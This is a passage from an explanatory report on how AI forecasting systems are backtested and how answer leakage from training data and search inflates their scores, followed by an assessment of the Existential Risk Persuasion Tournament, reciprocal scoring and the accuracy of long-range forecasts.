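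Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, trained on data up to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, which was better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, with a stated cutoff of September 2024. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. This is good evidence that DeepSeek was using answers it was supposed to ignore, though it comes from only one pair of models.

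Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal whether its forecast drew on knowledge of the outcome. The models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events, and an audit found no sign of such knowledge in 98.8% of their explanations. But their advantage on the older questions was larger than that of the other models (0.097 against 0.067 when all the models had to explain their reasoning). If a model's training data shows that a ceasefire never happened, the model can give it a 4% chance and justify this with the history of similar wars, and an evaluator would find nothing wrong with the argument.

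### AIA Forecaster against the superforecasters

*AIA Forecaster* probably has the most careful backtest behind a claim of parity with top humans. On two resolved rounds of ForecastBench, its system scored 0.108 and the superforecaster median was 0.111. The paper describes the two as indistinguishable, a more modest claim than Phan and colleagues made. The system's developers also looked for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. Metaculus considered the backtest the best attempt to show parity, but not conclusive.

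A leak rate of 1.65% per search result can still affect many questions, because a system may read dozens of results for each one. If it read 50 and leaks were spread at random, about 56% of the questions would have at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on the same few questions, so the real share would be lower, and many leaks may not reveal the answer. In the test by Tao and colleagues, though, Serper's results leaked 17% of the time and revealed 43% of the answers.

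Revealing the answers to 2% of the questions would be enough to produce a lead of 0.003, if the system would otherwise have averaged 0.15 on those questions. This doesn't show that leaks produced the lead, and luck could easily have done so too.

### Frozen archives and replayed histories

Avoiding search engines is the most reliable way to stop them from leaking answers. Since 2025, several groups have built backtests in which the system can search only a stored collection of old documents. These backtests differ in which documents they store and how they choose questions.

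#### Hindcast

*Hindcast*, from July 2026, uses an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, each stored with the exact time it was written. For each question the evaluator sets a cutoff, and the database returns nothing written later. The cutoff is the day before the market closes or the last day of the archive, whichever comes first.

The test used 216 Polymarket questions and nine open-weight models, all older than the questions. Each model answered once from memory and once after searching Reddit. From memory, five of the nine did worse than always answering 50%, so there is little sign that the models knew the answers. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight models. The largest relative improvement was 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179, for Qwen3-32B.

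Search helped most on sports and awards questions and hurt most on entertainment questions. Most of the entertainment questions were about whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always no. Without search, the models usually predicted no. When search returned enthusiastic posts by fans, they often switched to yes.

The archive prevents leaks from edited pages and wrong dates, but the outcomes still influenced which questions were chosen. The researchers used a language model that knew each result to find questions that Reddit users had discussed, and they kept only those with strong evidence for the side that won. This probably excluded questions on which Reddit users were confidently wrong, so searching is likely to help less on questions chosen without knowing the answer.

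The archive also leaves out posts with fewer than five points or three comments. If people voted after the event, this filter may favour posts that turned out to be right, as a modern search engine does.

#### FutureSim

*FutureSim*, from May 2026, replays the news one day at a time from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026. The system starts with about 7.1 million articles and 330 questions. Each day it can search and make or change forecasts before moving on to the next day, when new articles appear and some questions resolve. Goel and colleagues blocked access to the live internet and used snapshots of articles that later edits can't change. Their search tool relies on a language model that finished training in mid-2025, so it can't rank articles by what happened in 2026.

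The questions have no fixed options. A typical one asks who will be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister, and the system can name up to five people with a probability for each. The score is

1 − the sum of the squared errors, over every answer named and the correct one.

A system that assigns 55% probability to the correct answer and 25% and 10% to two wrong ones scores 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725. A system that makes no forecast scores 0, and one that is certain of a wrong answer scores −1.

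OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with its top choice correct on 25% of the questions. The models with downloadable weights scored below zero when run with standard software, so they would have done better by not answering. Without the daily supply of new articles, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell to 18%. It reached 31% when the model could answer each question separately on the day before that question resolved.

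FutureSim's weakness is that a language model wrote the questions from Al Jazeera articles published during the same three months. Goel and colleagues tried hard to prevent leaks and kept only 330 questions from more than 10,000 articles. They dropped a question about which country would face a review of its measles status alongside the United States, because news reports from November 2025 already pointed to Mexico.

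But a question about who will get a job still reveals that somebody will. DeepSeek V4 Pro often gave answers such as "no new appointment" and lost points for it, though in real life that would often be a sensible forecast. The filtering may also have favoured some systems, since models including GPT-5.5 helped select which questions to keep.

#### Recording the search results in advance

*ForecastGym* avoids most of these problems by collecting search results before the questions resolve. In September 2026 Tao and colleagues chose 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, all due to close within 14 days. Every two days they recorded what four search services returned for each question. Once the questions had resolved, any model could read the same results in the same order and make its forecasts. They also hid any result that showed the market's price for the question.

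All four models in the main comparison did worse than the market. On the last recorded date before each event, their Brier scores ranged from 0.217 to 0.244, compared with 0.176 for the market price.

| Possible leak | *Hindcast* | *FutureSim* | *ForecastGym* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Open: the selection used the outcomes | Partly closed by filtering | Closed: chosen before the outcomes |
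| Questions written from later news | Closed | Partly closed by filtering | Closed |
| Edited or misdated pages | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Ranking by later events | Mostly closed | Closed | Closed |
| Answers in training data | Closed for older models only | Closed for older models only | Closed for older models only |
| Human forecasts in search results | Open | Open | Question's own market price hidden |

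No archive can remove an answer from a model's training data, so every set of questions eventually becomes unusable for testing new models. Evaluators can check for this by asking a new model the questions without any documents. Tao and colleagues tried this with GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after their questions had resolved. It scored 0.266, worse than always answering 50%, so there was no sign that it had learned the outcomes in training. A model trained a few months later might have learned them, and the evaluator would then need to record a new set of questions.

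Recording fixes the searches as well as the results, so a system that would have thought of a better search can't run it. Missing information seems to be the models' main problem. Tao and colleagues examined the forecasts that trailed the market by the most, and attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts missing from the search results as to facts the models had misread. A replay may therefore underrate a system that is good at finding news.

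## An audit that planted leaks in models to measure the inflation

An evaluator who can't remove answers from a model's training data can still try to measure the inflation, which is how much those answers improved the model's backtest score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that the usual check can't measure it. They propose two methods that can, and test them on models in which they had planted leaks. The methods detect large leaks, but they could miss a leak that inflates a score by many times the narrow leads behind claims that AI matches top human forecasters. They also cover only leaks through training data. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish these from leaks through a system's inputs, such as search results.

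### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The usual check for leaks compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the model does better on the earlier questions, evaluators often conclude that it had seen some of the answers.

Zhang and Stadie ran this check on five leading models, using only ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They split each model's questions into an older and a newer half and compared its forecasts with the market price in each. Four of the five models did significantly better against the market on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier score. An auditor would have suspected all four of leakage, although none of the answers should have been in their training data.

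Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency. A model with a December 2025 cutoff has information that is still mostly current in January 2026 but seven months out of date by July. It can therefore forecast January's events better than July's without having seen any answers. Leakage also improves scores on earlier questions, so the check can't distinguish it from recency.

The fifth model, MiniMax M3, had a gap of only 0.017, which was not significant. Its cutoff was so late that its questions covered only about five months. When Zhang and Stadie compared all five models on questions from those months only, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on how long a period the questions cover, as we would expect if recency explained it.

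Zhang and Stadie also take this result as support for the stated cutoffs, but the support is weak, because a model trained on a few extra months of data could also show a gap over the full period and none from March 2026 onwards. Some of the four gaps may therefore come from real leaks. Even if they do, the argument that recency can look like leakage still holds.

Other evidence shows accuracy declining gradually, without a clean break at the cutoff. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tested older models on the Daily Oracle questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 78% on 2021 questions to 69% on 2023 questions, all before its April 2024 cutoff, and then to 62% on 2024 questions. Most models' accuracy declined even when the researchers gave them the article containing the answer.

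The check can also miss exposure to the answers, because a model may have seen the material and still show no drop after its cutoff. In *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers. On average, eight models scored 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But when the researchers blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection of papers, most models did worse after the cutoff. Rewriting a set of programming problems also removed a drop that earlier researchers had treated as a sign of leakage. Rewriting may make a memorised answer harder to use, in which case the inflation really is smaller.

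### Why more questions don't help

Zhang and Stadie prove that this problem has no solution within the backtest itself. Call the model's average Brier score m, and the score it would have had using only legitimate information m₀. Leakage L is the difference:

observed error = honest error − leakage, or m = m₀ − L.

After the cutoff there is no leakage, so the evaluator sees the honest error directly. Before the cutoff, the evaluator sees only m. Suppose a model scores 0.20 on questions after its cutoff and 0.15 on earlier ones. Three explanations fit equally well:

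| Honest error before the cutoff | Leakage | Observed error | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | The model knew more about that period |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | The model was equally good in both periods and saw some answers |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | The earlier questions were harder and the model saw more answers |

A Brier score can't exceed 1, so the inflation can be anywhere from 0 to 1 − m, which here is 0 to 0.85. Adding a million questions would make the measured score of 0.15 more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. Identical scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the earlier questions could be harder and leaks could offset the difference.

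The top of that interval is absurd, since it describes a model that, without leaks, would be certain and wrong every time. An evaluator could instead assume that the model would do at least as well as always saying 50%, which limits the inflation to 0.10. But several models in *Hindcast* did worse than that when they forecast from memory. A limit of 0.10 is also more than thirty times *AIA Forecaster*'s lead of 0.003 over the superforecasters. Narrowing the range further requires information from outside the backtest.

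### What a partial leak is worth

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that a leak moves the model's honest forecast h some fraction w of the way towards the outcome y:

forecast = (1 − w)h + wy.

The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − y). If b₀ is the honest squared error, (h − y)², the leaked forecast has a squared error of (1 − w)²b₀. Subtracting this from b₀ gives

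inflation = b₀ · w(2 − w).

Suppose that, without a leak, the model would have given a 30% probability to an event that happened. Its squared error would have been 0.7² = 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth raises it to 65% and reduces the squared error to 0.35² = 0.1225, a 75% reduction. Moving the forecast 30% of the way would reduce the error by 51%, and moving it 10% of the way would reduce it by 19%.

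If the honest forecast had been 90%, the same half-leak would have improved the score by only 0.0075 instead of 0.3675. Large inflation therefore requires an outcome that surprised honest forecasters and that the training data covered well enough for the model to learn. In a set of 100 half-leaked questions, five surprises like the first example would add more than twice as much inflation as 95 easy questions like the second, so the share of questions that leaked is a poor guide to the inflation. One half-leaked surprise among FiveThirtyNine's 177 questions could have produced its lead of 0.0018.

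The formula assumes that leaks only help, but models also misremember. When Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 events from before the models' cutoffs, the models often misremembered political and weather outcomes. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) concludes that confident false memories damage forecasts more than missing ones do. Zhang and Stadie's two methods don't depend on the formula and measure the net effect, so harmful memories can cancel out helpful ones.

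### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

The first method, which economists call regression discontinuity, relies on the benefit of recent information fading gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. The evaluator takes questions that resolved within, say, 90 days before or after the cutoff, measures the model's edge over the market price on each side, and takes the difference. A more careful version fits a line to each side and compares the two lines at the cutoff. The evaluator then repeats the test at dates when no cutoff occurred, where there should be no jump.

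This works only if the model's error without leaks would change smoothly through the cutoff and the stated cutoff date is correct. A sudden change in the kinds of question could create a false jump. Two other problems make real jumps look smaller. Some events, such as an election with decisive polls, are practically settled before they officially resolve, so the training data can legitimately contain the answers to some questions just after the cutoff. Events just before the cutoff may also have had too little time to appear in the training data.

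The jump also measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate leakage across the whole backtest, the evaluator has to extrapolate the leak-free error backward from the later questions. Zhang and Stadie tried this for one version of GPT-4o on dated programming problems. The correction to its success rate ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points, depending on the curve they fitted and how much later data they used.

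### Comparing with a clean model

The second method, difference-in-differences, uses a control model that can't have seen any of the answers. The evaluator gives both models the same questions and calculates how much better each does on the earlier ones. The control's improvement can come only from recency or from differences between the questions, so

inflation = target's improvement − control's improvement.

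Zhang and Stadie applied this to Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with GPT-5 as the control. Qwen3.5 scored 0.060 better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, and GPT-5 about 0.040 better, which leaves 0.020 as the estimated inflation. The estimate assumes that, without leaks, both models' performance would change by the same amount between the two periods. The models don't need to be equally good, because any constant difference between them cancels out.

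A weak control usually overstates leakage because it is too poor a forecaster to benefit from recency. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the leakage estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055. A control that benefits more from recency than the target does will understate leakage instead.

A suitable control is therefore hard to find. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides twelve models trained from scratch with strict annual cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, so they are unusually free of leaked information. But each has only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), so they are probably too weak to respond to recency as a leading model does.

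Evaluators can partly test the match by checking whether the difference between the two models stays constant on later questions that neither can have seen. The pairing of GPT-5 with Qwen3.5 failed this test. The mismatch would exaggerate leakage, so if it was the same on the earlier questions, it would not explain why the estimate was so small.

### Probes that only detect leaks

An auditor without a reliable cutoff or a clean control can ask the model each question in several different wordings and average its forecasts. The probe then tests whether higher forecasts go with outcomes that are higher still. For a calibrated forecaster with no leaks, the forecast says nothing about the remaining error. If a leak has moved every forecast partway to the truth, the forecasts are still too low for events that happen and too high for those that don't. This creates a positive covariance, a measure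 of how far two quantities rise and fall together, proportional to

w(1 − w).

The covariance can't measure the inflation because leaks of different sizes can give the same value. A model pulled 30% of the way to the truth and one pulled 70% of the way both give 0.21, but the leak removes 51% of the first model's error and 91% of the second's. A model that has fully memorised the answers gives zero, just like a clean one. Overconfidence also pushes the covariance below zero, so the evaluator has to recalibrate the forecasts first. In a test on Qwen3.5, Zhang and Stadie found a significant signal with one recalibration method but not with another.

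*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* tests memory more directly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Across many companies, it almost always chose "unknown" for dates after its December 2023 cutoff.

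The model's readings of news headlines also predicted returns better for the companies and dates where its answers indicated recall. This is good evidence that memory contributed to the forecasts, but the test doesn't measure what the model would have scored without it.

### Twin models with planted leaks

To check their methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie created two versions of Qwen3.5's base model. They trained both on about 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text, mixed with invented news-style documents about ForecastBench questions. One version's documents stated the real outcomes, while the clean version's covered the same topics but left the outcomes out. All the questions had resolved before April 2026, the pretend cutoff.

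The audit used 988 questions that the original model couldn't already answer confidently and correctly. It randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents. A separate language model checked that a reader could work out the answer from the leaked version but not from the clean one.

The inflation rose with the number of copies. One copy improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04 and 64 copies by 0.063. The score did not change significantly on questions with no documents (−0.003). Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a separate experiment that inserted test questions while training models from scratch. In Hubble, accuracy rose by 1 percentage point with one copy, 21 points with 16 copies and 40 points with 256.

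The clean twin also made a legitimate gain, beating the original model by 0.036 on the topics in its documents without being trained on the outcomes. Its jump at the pretend cutoff was 0.012, which was not significant.

| Test at the pretend cutoff | Leaked twin | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after gap | +0.053 | +0.001 |
| Jump within 90 days | +0.052 | +0.012 |
| Actual inflation per question | +0.024 | 0 |

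The jump test dated the leak correctly but estimated about twice the actual inflation. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the leaked twin shifted its forecasts toward "no" on all questions. This did little harm to its scores before the cutoff, where most answers were "no", but worsened them by 0.028 after it, where "yes" was more common. The clean twin's small jump explains some of the remaining overestimate. A jump therefore combines remembered answers with side effects of the leaked material, so its size isn't a direct measure of the inflation per question.

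The twins also don't show that the jump test is better than the usual check, because the simple gap separated them just as well. The experiment created only a little of the recency effect that distorted the check's results on real models.

#### Testing the partial-leakage formula

The formula predicted the inflation fairly well. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from how far the leaked twin's probabilities had moved, then predicted the inflation in five groups of questions, sorted by the clean twin's error. The prediction fell within the 95% interval in seven of ten comparisons across the two highest doses. With 64 copies, inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula overestimated inflation in the hardest group because the model had moved a smaller fraction of the way to the truth on those questions.

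Some of this concentration may come from how the questions were sorted. The inflation is the clean twin's error minus the leaked twin's, so grouping questions by the clean twin's error puts the clean twin's unlucky forecasts in the hardest group and exaggerates the inflation there. When Zhang and Stadie instead sorted the questions by how uncertain the market had been beforehand, the concentration disappeared. With 64 copies, inflation was 0.068 in the two thirds where the market had been more certain and 0.053 in the most uncertain third, where the formula predicted 0.127. An auditor who examined only the questions that had looked most uncertain would have missed most of the leakage.

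### What the audit found in leading models

Zhang and Stadie then applied both methods to leading models, using 1,646 resolved ForecastBench market questions. In the jump test, they also subtracted the average result of two other models to remove the effect of changes in the questions. The last column gives the smallest leak that each test had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard error.

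| Test | Model | Estimated leakage | 95% interval | Smallest detectable leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at cutoff | DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Jump at cutoff | Kimi K2.6 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Jump at cutoff | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| Jump at cutoff | GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Clean control | Qwen3.5 | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
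| Clean control | Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
| Clean control | DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| Clean control | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| Clean control | MiniMax M3 | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

None of the nine tests found significant positive leakage. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had significantly negative results, probably because GPT-5 was an imperfect control, though misleading memories could have the same effect.

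These results are weak evidence that the models are clean. The leaks planted in the twin had an average effect of 0.024, about half the smallest leak that the best of these tests could reliably detect. Detecting inflation as small as *AIA Forecaster*'s lead would take more than 200 times as many questions. The Qwen3.5 result is weaker still because its developer gives only a year for the cutoff, 2026, so Zhang and Stadie compared questions before and after July 2025. The model could have seen answers on both sides of that date, and equal leakage would cancel out.

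#### The exception: GPT-5.5

A more sensitive test did find a sign of leakage in GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that older OpenAI models made before the questions resolved, and those can't contain leaked answers. Compared with these forecasts, GPT-5.5's scores jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). The earlier test found a jump of only 0.034, possibly because its two comparison models had January 2026 cutoffs and might have seen the same answers.

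The jump is fairly good evidence that something changed at the cutoff, but only 60 of the questions resolved before it. The method also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff, so its normal errors are large. If side effects doubled the jump as they did in the twin, the inflation per question would be closer to 0.04.

The jump test has also worked on real models where researchers already had evidence of leakage. On dated programming problems, it found jumps of 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs, and no significant jumps at the other dates tested.

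### Reporting a leakage-adjusted score

If an evaluator can estimate the average inflation across the backtest, the correction is simple:

adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + inflation.

The evaluator adds the estimated inflation to scores where lower is better and subtracts it from scores where higher is better. Suppose lower is better, and a system scores 0.110 in a backtest while the crowd scores 0.120. If the estimated inflation is 0.020, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.035, the system's adjusted score is 0.130, with an interval from 0.115 to 0.145. The system no longer has a clear lead and may be worse than the crowd. The full interval should be wider, because the measured score is also uncertain.

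The evaluator should name the cutoff or control model used for the correction and show how the estimate changes with other reasonable choices. They should report a jump at the cutoff alongside the unadjusted score, without adding it to that score, because the jump measures leakage only near that date and may include side effects. If the test finds nothing, they should report the smallest leak it could have detected instead of calling the backtest clean.

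Zhang and Stadie recommend avoiding the correction altogether by testing on future questions whenever the evaluator can wait for the outcomes.

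## Forecasts due in decades: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and consistency checks

Waiting for future questions to resolve is the safest way to avoid leaked answers, but it doesn't help with a forecast about 2100. Researchers have instead scored such forecasts by how well they agree with those of other skilled people, by the forecaster's record on earlier questions, and by whether the forecasts contradict one another. These methods can expose some bad forecasters, but they can't show that a forecast about 2100 is accurate.

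### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. They answered 172 questions about nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100. They also tried to persuade one another, and the institute paid bonuses for arguments that succeeded.

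The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds in four months of discussion.

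Even the outcome in 2100 might not settle the disagreement. If humanity has died out, nobody could score the forecasts. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99% and the experts gave it 94%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 99/94, or about 1.05. If no catastrophe happens either, the factor for the catastrophe question is 91/80, or about 1.14.

The medians also depend on who took part and how the institute asked the questions. Readers discussing the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with these risks. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("1 in so many")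 instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between 1% and 6%.

### Paying people to predict each other

A prize for being right in 2100 gives forecasters little reason to work hard in 2022. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting another skilled group's forecasts. The organiser divides the forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

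A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question honestly should do the same, because an honest estimate is then the best guess at that team's median. But lazy answers can also win, as in the paper's example, where three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if their answers match. If the other two say zero, the third gains nothing by doing the research. Agreeing on a lazy answer no longer works if everyone knows that at least one participant always does the work.

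#### The evidence that it works

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with ten questions on topics such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases, all of which resolved within weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. The first group could win a bonus for accuracy, the second could win a bonus for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a prize draw unrelated to accuracy.

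| Incentive | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random prize draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The errors are in standard deviations. Reciprocal scoring did almost as well as scoring against outcomes on the central forecasts (p = 0.40), but significantly worse on the full range of forecasts (p = 0.03), where it achieved about two thirds of outcome scoring's improvement over the prize draw.

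Reciprocal scoring and outcome scoring nearly tied on central forecasts, but the estimated difference between them is imprecise. Judging by the standard errors in the paper, reciprocal scoring could be worse than outcome scoring by about 0.15, which is most of the 0.19 that outcome scoring gained over the prize draw. Reciprocal scoring was still clearly better than no incentive.

The experiment also had an advantage that forecasts about 2100 lack, because the superforecasters whom participants had to match were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes. That prize rewarded accuracy, so participants had good reason to expect careful forecasts. When two teams forecast extinction, neither can be scored on the outcome, so each can rely only on the other's diligence.

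#### Why it rewards shared mistakes

Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both teams make. Write each forecast as

forecast = truth + shared error + individual error.

A forecast and the other team's median both contain the truth and the shared error, which cancel out when the organiser subtracts the median from the forecast. Only the individual errors affect the prize. A forecaster who corrects the shared error moves away from the other team's median and earns less.

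Karger and colleagues' second study shows how large a shared error can be. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how 13 policies would change that number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. They did worse on 2021, forecasting about 110,000 deaths, but the country had already recorded almost 317,000 by the end of that September.

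If the other team's median was near 280,000, someone who had correctly forecast 379,000 would have missed that median by about 99,000 and lost money despite being right. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes adjusted their answers away from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

The teams' agreement on the policies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both could read the same epidemiological models. Later studies supported some of their rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But several of those studies found only weak evidence for the teams' favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

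Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address the problem of private information. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster can safely use the article. This works for facts that other people would accept once they found them, but not for a correct but unpopular view of how a pandemic will develop, which the other team may have considered and rejected.

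Using language models would make the problem worse. Two teams of copies of the same model would predict each other's answers almost perfectly, whatever the model forecast for 2100. Using different models would only partly help, since different models tend to make the same errors.

#### Who predicted the others best

In the 2022 tournament, the people best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) add in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. These participants also made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

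This could mean that the worried participants had poorer judgement, but a simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Someone whose own view is near the median will therefore predict the median well without any special skill. If most participants had been too complacent about AI, the few who saw the danger would still have overestimated how many agreed with them. The institute has noted that people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to long-range ones.

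### The first questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

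Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
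| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four of these outcomes, so together they are closer to a single result that favours the experts by a factor of two or three. Multiplying the four ratios would give a factor of about 65, but that assumes the outcomes are independent.

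The experts may also have forecast AI better because they expected technology in general to advance quickly, which would explain why they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

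Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. They were still far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

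The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. A high score on such questions mainly shows that a forecaster expects things to continue as before. It is limited evidence that they can forecast the risk of extinction decades ahead, which depends on when things will stop continuing as before.

#### No link to long-term views

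The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust more. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was significant.

This is weak evidence that skill and risk estimates are unrelated. With 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.15. Luck in the accuracy scores also pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If skill explained only 30% of the variation in scores on these 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.27 would show up as about 0.15 (0.27 × √0.3). A modest link could therefore go undetected.

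Even a strong correlation would show only what accurate short-term forecasters believe about 2100. An evaluator would still need a reason to think that their skill extends that far.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. The 2030 results will provide more evidence about medium-term forecasting than about forecasting catastrophes, because neither group expects a catastrophe by then. If the yearly risk were constant, their forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100 would imply only about a 1% chance (superforecasters) or a 2% chance (experts) by the end of 2030.

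### When short-term skill carries over

Few old forecasts can help here, because most were too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, also found that some precise forecasts can't be checked because nobody still collects the necessary data. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied a rare exception in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Tetlock asked for precise probabilities in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 the 25-year forecasts had all resolved.

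Forecasters predicted which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which countries' borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. These things change slowly and have known causes, so the researchers thought forecasters had a fair chance. The researchers counted forecasters as experts if they had worked on the subject professionally.

| Subject | Experts' average Brier score | Non-experts' average Brier score | Added error per year of distance |
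|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Experts on nuclear weapons forecast better than other people, and at 10 and 25 years they also clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. Experts on borders had no advantage, and accuracy on borders fell two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls faster on subjects where expertise gave no advantage at short range.

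That is a sensible rule, but the evidence for it covers only two subjects and very few people. The 1988 survey had 13 participants, including four nuclear experts, and the 1997 survey had 34, including 11 nuclear experts and nine border experts. The apparently high significance of the difference on nuclear weapons (p < 0.001) comes from a test that treats 126 combinations of country, survey and deadline as independent, although only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. A forecaster who was right about Pakistan in 1997 could get credit for it at three deadlines.

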